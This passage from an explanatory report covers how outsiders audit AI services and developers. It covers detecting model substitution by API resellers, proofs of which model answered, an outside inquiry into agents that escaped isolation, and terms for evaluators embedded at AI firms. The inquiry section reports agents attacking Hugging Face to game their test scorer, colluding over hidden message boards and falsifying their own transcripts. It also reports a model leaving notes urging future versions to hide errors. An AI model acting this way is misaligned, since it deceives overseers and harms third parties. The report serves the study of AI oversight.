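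Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, studied how a dishonest provider could evade such tests. The provider could substitute a quantised version of the model, which stores its numbers less precisely and so costs less to run. In earlier research, software trained to tell different models' writing apart was right about 98% of the time, but the same kind of software was right only about 50% of the time, no better than guessing, at telling a model from its quantised version. The provider could also send only some requests to the substitute. When a fifth of the answers came from a quantised model, the test from Gao and colleagues flagged the service no more often than it flags an honest one.

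### What the audits of 2026 found

The most detailed audit of real services covered "shadow APIs", which resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the developers do not offer them. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 of these services, whose addresses appeared in the code of 187 academic papers. They tested three popular ones that each sold the same eight models, for a total of 24 endpoints. Their main method was to send a fixed set of queries and compare the answers with the "fingerprints" of known models.

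At 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.83%), the answers matched a different model from the one advertised. Another three matched the advertised model only loosely. The model one service sold as OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, for example, most resembled Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Zhang and colleagues also tested fingerprinting on endpoints they built themselves, some serving the advertised model and others a substitute. It wrongly flagged 3% of the genuine cases and missed 5% of the substitutions. The test from Gao and colleagues wrongly flagged 4.67% and missed 18.67%.

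The researchers treat a fingerprint match as support for a model's identity, not proof, and their results justify that caution. In four of the 11 mismatches, the fingerprint pointed to a larger or newer model than the one the customer had ordered, which cost savings alone would not easily explain. A correct fingerprint also did not guarantee normal performance. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprint test on all three services but answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly there, compared with 84% through Google's own API.

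Safety results were also unreliable. Under one method of tricking a model into harmful answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 for harmfulness through Google's API but about 0.67 through the resellers. A researcher who tested it through a reseller would have thought Google's model was safer than it was.

API gateways, which offer many developers' models through a single account, can have the same problem as shadow APIs. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, examined ten commercial gateways. They compared the gateways' answers to questions in mathematics, science, recent events and geography with patterns recorded from the developers' own APIs. They also held 25-turn conversations to check whether a gateway dropped the beginning without saying so. They report undisclosed model substitutions, lost context and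 bills that did not match the advertised prices.

In October 2026, Mei, Tian and colleagues at TokenRhythm Technologies published a method in *API-TAIL* for the harder case, in which a provider sends only a small share of requests to a substitute model. They run a copy of the advertised model on their own computers and calculate how surprising each of the service's answers would be if that model had written it. An honest provider may use a different temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choices are, but this shifts the scores of all the answers together. The software finds the temperature that best cancels the shift, then counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations too surprising. It raises an alarm if the count exceeds a limit, which was seven out of 200 in one configuration.

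On 26 honest endpoints, the method gave a false alarm in at most 6.9% of audits. With 200 requests, it had at least a 69% chance of detecting a service that sent a tenth of them to a substitute, in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute model and test conditions. Each audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took two to eight minutes on a graphics chip. The detection rates come from simulated cheating, in which the researchers mixed answers from different models. One substitute, the previous release of the same model on its developer's own platform, was almost impossible to detect under ordinary user settings. In 79% to 99% of audits, the method also flagged a service that openly adds its own system prompt.

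All of these methods need a trustworthy reference to compare with. For an open model, that is the published weights. Only the developers have the weights for Claude and GPT, so Zhang and colleagues used the developers' own APIs as the reference. This can expose a reseller, but it cannot show whether the developer itself serves the model that an evaluator tested before release. The nearest substitute is to store the answers from the earlier test and compare them with new ones. A difference would show that something had changed, but the cause might be an update, a new system prompt or a stricter classifier.

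### How many prompts a test needs

A small amount of substitution is hard to notice because it lowers the average score only slightly. Suppose the advertised model answers 90% of test prompts correctly and a cheaper substitute answers 80%. If the service sends 30% of requests to the substitute, the tester will see an average score of 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 80% = 87%.

The tester wants at most a 5% chance of accusing an honest service and an 80% chance of catching this one. If *p* is the honest rate (0.90) and *r* is the mixed rate (0.87), the number of prompts required is approximately

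*n* = [(1.96 × √(*p*(1−*p*)) + 0.84 × √(*r*(1−*r*))) / (*p* − *r*)]²

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the 5% and the 80%. The top of the fraction is 0.588 + 0.283 = 0.871. Dividing by 0.03 and squaring gives about 840 prompts. This assumes the tester knows the 90% figure exactly. A tester who must also measure it needs about 1,770 prompts for each of the two systems.

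If the service sends only 10% of requests to the substitute, the observed rate is 89% and the tester needs about 7,200 prompts. The method in *API-TAIL* usually needs only 200 because it uses the wording of each answer, while this test records only whether the answer was right.

Now suppose the service recognises the tester and sends all of the tester's requests to the advertised model. The observed rate is 90%, as it would be for an honest service. Because none of the prompts reaches the substitute, the test will flag the service only 5% of the time, by chance, whether the tester sends 840 prompts or 840,000.

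Volkswagen used this kind of recognition to pass emissions tests. Bucknall and colleagues quote the US Environmental Protection Agency's 2015 notice to the company, which described software that sensed a test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the running time of the engine and the air pressure. Outside the test, the software let the emission controls underperform. Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the discrepancy by putting portable measuring equipment in diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators investigated and threatened to withhold approval of its next models. An AI developer would not need such software, since it usually knows who is testing and when. Outsiders would also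 find the deception harder to expose, because anyone can buy a car and test it independently, but a closed model never leaves the company's servers.

### Testing as an ordinary customer

The closest equivalent of a road test is to buy access anonymously. A tester can open several accounts, send prompts that resemble everyday use and repeat the test at irregular times. The fees are low, and a company that wanted to deceive the tester would have to give the real model to everyone who might be a tester. The anonymity does not have to be perfect, but each account the company recognises increases the number of prompts the tester has to pay for. In the example above, if the company recognises half of the accounts, the observed rate rises to 88.5% and the tester needs about 3,300 prompts instead of 840.

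Some tests are difficult to disguise. Cai and colleagues describe how a provider could compare incoming prompts with well-known benchmark questions and send the matches to the real model. Questions about making a pathogen more dangerous stand out even more, and may get the account closed. Without legal protection, an uninvited tester also risks being sued for breaking the service's terms.

An anonymous tester also gives up the access that comes with an invitation. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that safeguards on the public version can hide what a model can do, and that limits on the number of requests can leave too few answers for a statistically sound result. An evaluator can get around part of this problem by testing the model with the developer's help before release, then putting some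 ordinary prompts to the public service from anonymous accounts and comparing the answers. But a matching result covers only those prompts, accounts and dates.

### Proving which model answered

A developer could also keep signed records. It would first compute a hash of the model's weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. During an evaluation, and later in ordinary use, each answer would carry a digital signature linking it to that hash, the system prompt and the time. Bucknall and colleagues suggest a simpler approach, giving every model version an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing about how the model works. They think developers could do this soon.

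Signed records require little extra computing. The main drawback for the developer is that customers and rivals would see every change, including unannounced ones. The signature proves only that the company made a statement, and the company could still sign the name of one model while running another. But the record would replace a vague assurance with a specific claim that an employee or a court could later show to be false.

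Secure hardware reduces the need to trust the company. A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a chip that the owner of the computer cannot secretly alter. The chip calculates a hash of the software and weights loaded into it and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. A customer can then check that the hash matches the expected one before sending a request.

Cai and colleagues measured how much the check slowed a small Llama model running on a single Nvidia H100 chip. Output fell by less than 3%, from 971 to 943 tokens a second, with 64 requests at once, and by about 15% with one request at a time. Frontier models run on many chips together, so the slowdown for them could be different. Customers would have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the AI company, and someone would have to confirm that the expected hash belongs to the model that the evaluators tested.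 The check also doesn't cover a system prompt or classifier that runs outside the sealed area, or answers to customers who never ask for proof.

Zero-knowledge proofs would not require special chips. The developer publishes a commitment to its weights, which hides them but prevents anyone from changing them later. With each answer, the developer sends a mathematical proof that the committed weights produced it, which the customer can check without seeing the weights. Generating these proofs takes a lot of computation. In *zkLLM* (2024), Haochen Sun and colleagues reported that they could prove a run of a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes, but a chatbot normally replies within seconds and frontier models are much larger. A developer might prove only a random sample of answers, provided that it could not predict which ones a customer would challenge. The proofs leave the same gaps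 as secure hardware in verifying what surrounds the model, and neither method can show that a correctly identified model is safe.

### Keeping the questions private

Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret. If they send the questions through the developer's API, the developer can record them, train the next model on them or adjust the current one to do well on that test. Some developers promise certain customers that they will not keep their data, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify this. Because of this risk, the creators of the ARC-AGI reasoning test evaluated OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set of questions that they were prepared to see leak, rather than on their fully private set.

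Bucknall and colleagues describe a mutual privacy problem in which each side needs information that the other wants to keep secret. The evaluator wants to know which version it is testing and how the developer built it. The developer wants to know that the evaluator is staying within the agreed limits, which is hard to confirm without seeing the evaluator's questions. They found that most proposed solutions protect only the developer. Several let the developer see the whole test, and one requires it to approve all of the evaluator's code.

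Secure hardware could protect both sides by running a secret test on a secret model in a place that neither can look into. One early demonstration did this, but it could run only benchmark tests, and it revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator. Charnock and colleagues add that all the parties had to be online at once, and that such privacy tools must become more efficient before companies can rely on them for large models. Alternatively, a neutral intermediary could see everything and tell each side only what it needs to know. This would require no new technology, but the developer would have to give up some control, and both sides would have to trust the same person or organisation.

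Developers can fairly object that tests are worse when evaluators keep their methods secret. The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, tested one of Anthropic's models. Anthropic's staff wrote afterwards that they could have helped it find more worrying behaviour if they had known more about its methods. Bucknall and colleagues accept that developers often know best how to test their own models. They answer that a developer can share that knowledge without seeing the questions, by giving evaluators deeper access and more information, even if the evaluators then spend some time rediscovering what the developer's staff already know.

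## The outside investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident

An investigator working in a developer's offices can read internal records and question staff, but the company decides which records and staff are available and for how long. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI let three outside researchers into its offices to study the Hugging Face incident, a serious failure. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings and the terms of their access.

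In early July, OpenAI began a large test of its models' hacking skills using ExploitGym, a set of exercises in breaking into software. It launched tens of thousands of AI agents, each meant to work in isolation. Many of the exercises were impossible, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, between 11 and 13 July. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July.

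### Six days at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR worked on the inquiry with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR. They took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models for their analysis, worth about $400,000 by their estimate.

On 29 July, they agreed with OpenAI on seven questions. Six were close to questions METR had already proposed for such cases: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the ExploitGym test had contributed to the behaviour. The question was fair, and the answer was partly yes, since an estimated 30% to 40% of the test's targets are impossible to break into in the way the task demands. The answer could also shift some responsibility away from OpenAI.

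OpenAI also set the period the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly everything the researchers saw dated from 7 July or later. At the Black Hat security conference, OpenAI had said that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and kept compromising OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but both matters were outside the investigation's scope.

The researchers planned to spend two days on the premises but made three two-day visits because the first records were too incomplete to support firm conclusions.

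| Visit | Records from OpenAI | State of the findings |
|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80 selected transcripts of agents' work, then 200 more; the full message board arrived late on the last day | Too uncertain for confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same transcripts, about 285 in all | Clearer on the agents' reasoning, but with most of the attack-related activity missing |
| 15–16 August | About 1,200 transcripts, some of them already in the first set | Nearly complete for the week of the attack |

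The researchers found the gap in the transcripts with a check during their second visit. They drew 100 messages at random from the message board and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the researchers could find the author of only three. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample, estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity, and collected a fuller set. On the third visit, the researchers traced 99 out of 100 messages to an agent in the transcripts. The check does not rule out deliberate deception, because OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts, but the company would have had to remove an agent from both to hide it.

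The researchers had asked for broader records on 3 August. OpenAI decided to go ahead without those records because collecting them would take too long, and the researchers agreed on the condition that they could describe what was missing. That condition seems to have given the researchers some leverage. Their first two drafts stated what the records could not support, and OpenAI invited them back after each one.

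The researchers did not discover until their third visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. All the graphs in the published report are based on the records they received during that visit.

### Using AI to read the evidence

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If each of the 1,300 had just one million, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 65,000 hours to finish them, more than 30 years of full-time work. The researchers therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the researchers checked what they could by hand.

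The AI made mistakes that the researchers did not notice for some time. It left a large amount of data out of one draft graph and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the AI's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI agent that the researchers had review the case suggested that the first might have overstated the problem. Wijk called the AI analysis "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

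Sol had also taken part in the attack, so the researchers were using one of the models they were investigating. This is an extreme case of the overlap that lowers a score on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale. Wijk and colleagues did not notice Sol lying to them, but are not confident that they would have caught it. They think a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of Sol's errors, but they could not have done the work in six days without AI.

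### What the inquiry added

OpenAI had already disclosed the attack and the existence of the message boards. The Indian Express described the researchers' report as the most comprehensive account so far, with new details of how the agents coordinated their plans and tried to keep them secret. On the same day, OpenAI published its own 38-page report, which covered the whole two months in less depth.

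Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. In July, OpenAI had said that the agents' aim was to steal solutions to the test, The Decoder reported. Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, about 60% were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, while about 30% were mainly after solutions or other agents' transcripts. These figures are rough because AI classified the motives and the researchers had no time to check the results carefully.

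The agents had worked out the answers to their tasks days before the attack. But they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify cheats, so they did not simply submit the answers. OpenAI was not using such a check, and the answers alone would have earned full marks.

This mistaken belief also led agents to falsify the record of what they had done in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the cases the researchers found were small tests, apparently meant to deceive the scorer rather than people. The researchers looked for larger-scale falsification and found none, but acknowledge that a successful attempt might leave no trace. OpenAI's assurance that it had not edited the transcripts does not rule out falsification by the agents themselves.

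Agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, yet more than 90% of those already established on the message board joined in. A search of all the transcripts found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, but none of those agents did.

### What the researchers could not determine

Some of the gaps came from the agreed terms. The researchers did not examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. One researcher told them that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why they followed orders from the message board. Investigating that possibility was out of scope, as was judging OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned remedies.

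The outside researchers could not run the unreleased model behind most of the attack either. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and blocked even its own researchers from accessing it. This was a sensible precaution after the model attacked another company, but it ruled out experiments on how the model behaves under different conditions.

Some questions within the investigation's scope also went unanswered. Many agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment on 12 July, and the researchers never learned why. They also could not rule out that agents had deleted messages, because agents had gained administrator access to the system that held the message board by 19 July and OpenAI did not copy the board's contents until 20 July. The researchers still consider significant deletions unlikely.

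### Redactions, edits and independence

OpenAI agreed at the outset that the researchers could describe the general scope and terms of the inquiry, but it could remove any other non-public information. The researchers' private version had 100 or more direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30, so the researchers had to cut or paraphrase the rest. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the research model, citing intellectual property. The researchers made corrections and revised the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to other comments from OpenAI.

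In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues write that METR relies on good working relationships with companies. They knew their work could discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents in future, and they say this affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They still stand by their conclusions. The evaluator in the invented example at the start, who hoped for further work, faced similar pressure. But Wijk and colleagues also had a less self-interested worry, that companies might stop sharing information about such incidents with anyone. Because the earlier drafts are private, readers cannot judge how much the wording changed.

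Critics objected to the terms as a whole. Mother Jones pointed to the short visits and the reliance on AI, and called the result "not exactly a complete study". The Indian Express reported that OpenAI had dictated the terms and limited the scope to the week of the attack. A company can shape a report by choosing the questions, dates and records, even if it deletes nothing from the text.

The report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed no information that was important to the conclusions. This offers some assurance, because the researchers could have withheld the statement if OpenAI had cut something important and refused to let them describe the cut. They lacked this protection in a separate METR and Redwood review of OpenAI's monitoring system that summer, where they could not disclose redactions independently, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators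 find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. But the statement covers only redactions, not records that the researchers never received or questions they had agreed not to ask.

### What a root-cause investigation would need

In May, METR's Frontier Risk Report documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. In late July, METR set out what it considers a proper investigation. It wants companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it closely. The table compares the access METR asks for, as reported by The Decoder, with what the researchers got in August.

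| Access for a full investigation | Access in the August inquiry |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour | No access to the main model |
| Complete transcripts or the test environments | Nearly complete transcripts for one week |
| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Automated searches of the training data | None |
| Ideally, experiments that remove parts of the training data | None |

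The last two are the most important for finding a cause. A search of the training data could show how often agents had cheated in similar ways during training and whether they were rewarded for it. An experiment could then test a suspected cause. For example, if investigators thought teamwork exercises had taught the agents to obey the message board, the developer could train a version of the model without those exercises and repeat the test. If the new agents ignored the board, the exercises were probably part of the cause.

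Such experiments are expensive, and only the developer can run them on its own training data. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months and that a narrower one can give the public basic facts sooner. The August inquiry was a narrower one, and it provided such facts. The further assessment that OpenAI agreed with METR in November is also narrower than METR had proposed.

### What a court can demand

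OpenAI could refuse any of METR's requests, but it has less choice when a state government uses its legal powers. In October 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served the company with an investigative subpoena, a legally binding demand for evidence. He sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

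The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about their safety. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* also reports an allegation that the company ignored or missed earlier signs that its agents were escaping their test environment. Bonta brings two claims. One is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is for public nuisance, which under state law means harm to a community or a considerable number of people.

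The complaint attributes its figure of more than 80 losses of control to OpenAI's reports to the attorney general's office. IBTimes UK notes that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, but the figure is directly relevant to whether there was a wider pattern, which the METR and Redwood researchers had agreed not to examine. It is unclear whether OpenAI gave the figure voluntarily or in response to the subpoena.

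If the case proceeds, the state's lawyers can demand internal documents and data, send the company written questions and examine employees under oath. A judge can enforce these demands and penalise a refusal. Relevant evidence could include security logs from May and June, messages showing what managers knew, and records of how OpenAI trained the research model. The company can object that a request is too broad or covers confidential legal advice. It can also ask the court to protect trade secrets, but judges often do this by limiting who may see the material, so the state's lawyers and experts may still get it.

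Lawsuits have drawbacks as investigations. They can take years, and a settlement may keep much of the evidence from the public. Lawyers also look for proof of liability rather than a scientific explanation. OpenAI's staff spoke openly to the researchers in August, but may be more guarded when their answers could be used against their employer.

Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI install monitoring systems and secure its test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). He also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and pay $2,500 per defendant for each violation. The court could count violations in different ways, but if it counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two named defendants would together owe $400,000, about the value of the model use that OpenAI gave the researchers.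 The changes to OpenAI's testing would probably matter more than the fines.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem and would continue to engage with the attorney general's office. According to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the steps he listed include publishing independent reports. OpenAI is therefore now citing outside scrutiny in its public defence. Bonta argues in the complaint that the full extent of the violations remains unknown because of the company's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations". As of 17 November, no court had ruled on either claim.

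## Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI. Embedded evaluators work inside a developer for weeks or months and use some of its internal systems, so they have time to find out which records exist and follow up on what they see. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators who test models from outside often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

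AI companies had worked with outsiders for years before they considered embedding any. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early model checkpoints since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. Those tests mostly measured what a model could do. An embedded evaluator can also examine how the company trains its models, monitors them and responds when something goes wrong.

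### The promises of September 2026

In a September essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed bringing outside evaluators into AI companies. He said the evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", as Reuters reported. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to his company's internal systems. Days later, OpenAI added that assessors should have "editorial independence".

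Amodei's phrase is about what evaluators may say, while Altman's is about what they may see. Evaluators need enough access to have much to report and the freedom to publish it, or only the company will learn what they find.

OpenAI qualified its promise that month. It said that companies and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing, and should disclose their methods and conflicts of interest. It also said that assessors should control their findings while companies protect sensitive information. This left open who decides whether information is sensitive when a finding depends on it.

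Evaluators set out their own minimum conditions in a public letter the same month. More than 200 people signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and a former OpenAI whistleblower. They asked for full editorial control, protection from retaliation, and meaningful disclosure and reduction of conflicts of interest, according to Reuters and Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). They also wanted each company to admit several evaluation groups and give them all the same access as its own safety staff. A company would then find it harder to replace a group whose findings it disliked without the others noticing.

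### The October dispute over publication

By early October, the companies and the evaluators were negotiating contracts. Two unnamed people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared leaks of trade secrets. One of the two people said the measures under discussion included having company employees watch the embedded teams at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

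The second measure would prevent some leaks, but fewer people would be able to compare companies' practices. Employees might be less willing to speak frankly to an evaluator while being watched, even if the observer never interfered.

Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that "significant control" did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said it had told previous evaluators that they controlled their methods, criteria and conclusions and decided what to publish. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides built a working relationship. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said it normally redacted confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

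These replies are at least partly compatible with what the sources said. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators' reports, and OpenAI could have a lot of control through redactions without approving a whole text. The talks were also moving quickly, and by 8 October Anthropic's position towards some evaluators appeared to have changed, according to one person familiar with the matter.

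Four AI developers had already let METR test internal models and read their chains of thought for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, on the risk of AI agents intentionally causing harm within an AI company. METR wrote a private report for each company, which could then approve the evidence METR would disclose, but METR says that none of the companies had editorial control over the public report.

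As an invented example, suppose METR learned privately that agents at one company had switched off a monitor 12 times in a month. Under these terms, the company could keep the incidents and their number out of the public report, but it could not make METR write that the monitor was reliable. If the company did withhold them, METR could still reach a harsher conclusion because of what it had seen, but readers would have to trust its judgement without seeing that evidence.

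### Anthropic's terms for Faculty and METR

In mid-September, Anthropic announced that its first embedded evaluator would be Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic said at the time that the two companies were still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report. By mid-October, the planned work covered model evaluations, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and assessments of whether models behave as intended.

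Accenture also helps promote Anthropic's tools to large companies, so bad news about Claude could hurt Accenture's own sales. The press releases did not mention this potential conflict. When NPR asked about it, Accenture pointed to the press releases and Anthropic did not respond. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that "independence and transparency are critical" if people are to trust what evaluators report.

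Anthropic later said that evaluators need to be independent of the developer and should not, for example, hold its shares or receive funding from it, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. The Accenture arrangement shows why a rule about shares and funding may be too narrow. A consultancy can satisfy it and still earn money by selling the developer's product to third parties.

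METR's terms are clearer. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture (the model's design) remain off limits.

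Each exclusion has an ordinary justification but also keeps relevant information from METR. Without customer data, METR may miss harm that occurs only in everyday use. If lawyers direct a company's inquiry into an incident, some of the findings may be privileged and therefore withheld. With access to the architecture, METR could tell whether a new model does more of its reasoning in internal numbers that nobody can read.

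Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's findings on its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions only in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what was in it. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic has also encouraged its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, the risks that a model's behaviour will not match its developer's intentions. METR said its report would describe the scope of its work, its access and other limits.

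Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. The daily work may be similar, but METR is at Anthropic by invitation, whereas a bank can't choose its inspectors or remove them.

Other evaluators at Anthropic have fewer rights. The company is developing three tiers:

- In the first tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
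- In the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge.
- In the third, they get employee-like access and similar publication rights to the second tier. METR was the only evaluator at this level in October.

SecureBio is in the first tier. It published a pilot review of one Anthropic risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the next report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after this review. A company can reasonably start with a limited trial, since an evaluator it doesn't know might mishandle secrets. But the prospect of gaining more access and publication rights also gives a first-tier evaluator another reason to be agreeable.

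Some early evidence suggests that METR can publish findings with uncomfortable consequences for Anthropic. In early November, it released an assessment of how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up developing its models. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the report raised concerns about how close the leading companies are to having AI build more powerful AI on its own, and some people called for new regulation. A company can more easily accept a finding that its models are very capable than a finding that its safeguards failed, so the agreement may still face a harder test.

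### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. All four study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models. The agreements give them different tasks and rights.

Apollo has the most detailed public terms. It will investigate "subversion", which means a model covertly working against its developer's intentions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post in his newsletter on AI, quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess:

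1. Training did not give the models an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke it, do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use at OpenAI.
4. If a model did reason its way to subversion, OpenAI could detect that reasoning.

The first claim needs checking because OpenAI has reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, during its training, began leaving notes advising future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. Apollo can investigate whether training encourages such conduct by examining records from reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. The records include the model's available reasoning and the reward for each attempt, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If attempts that concealed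 a mistake earned higher rewards than attempts that admitted one, that would be evidence against the first claim. Apollo can also question checkpoints from different stages of training to see when a behaviour first appeared.

METR has agreed to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. It can choose its priorities within that run and design its own experiments. The two have also agreed in principle on another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring system. In a footnote quoted by Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged that the first assessment would be "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed in October. In that proposal, METR said evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

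Transluce will look for gaps in the tests that OpenAI uses to check a model's alignment after training. It can see only the models and safety documents that OpenAI has approved in advance.

Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Its researchers will monitor training runs and help fix undesired behaviour. OpenAI says this work is mainly for its own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may well make OpenAI's models safer, but an expert who helps fix a model is poorly placed to judge whether the fix was good enough.

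#### Time and money

Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months but did not say when they would start. METR's work covers a particular training run. Press accounts give no length of stay for METR, Transluce or Goodfire.

METR takes no fee, but on its *Featured Research* page it lists Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among the companies that have given it access and let it use their models for free. OpenAI is also providing Apollo with the computing power it needs. Press accounts don't say whether OpenAI pays Apollo, Transluce or Goodfire a fee.

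Goodfire has a more unusual tie to OpenAI, which considered buying it for more than $5 billion, according to a report by The Information that Mowshowitz cites. Goodfire declined, reportedly because it thought it could be more valuable without the sale. If the report is right, Goodfire has shown that it doesn't simply do what OpenAI wants, though it may still hope for a better offer.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California State Assembly, told Jefferson Public Radio that some evaluators had said to her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

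#### People and messages

Mother Jones reported that OpenAI can in many cases approve the individual members of an assessor's team and choose which of its own employees they talk to. Apollo can suggest people to interview, but OpenAI decides. If an OpenAI employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo's staff must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors really seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not yet on the list.

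In an interview, an employee can tell an evaluator that a test stopped working in June, or that an important record, which the evaluator might otherwise never ask for, is kept somewhere else. Internal messages show what people said before they knew that an outsider would read them, and they are harder to tidy up afterwards. They also contain personal remarks and commercial secrets unrelated to safety, so OpenAI has a reason to withhold the full archive. It could give assessors only the channels in which staff discuss training, monitoring and incidents.

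### What Apollo may publish

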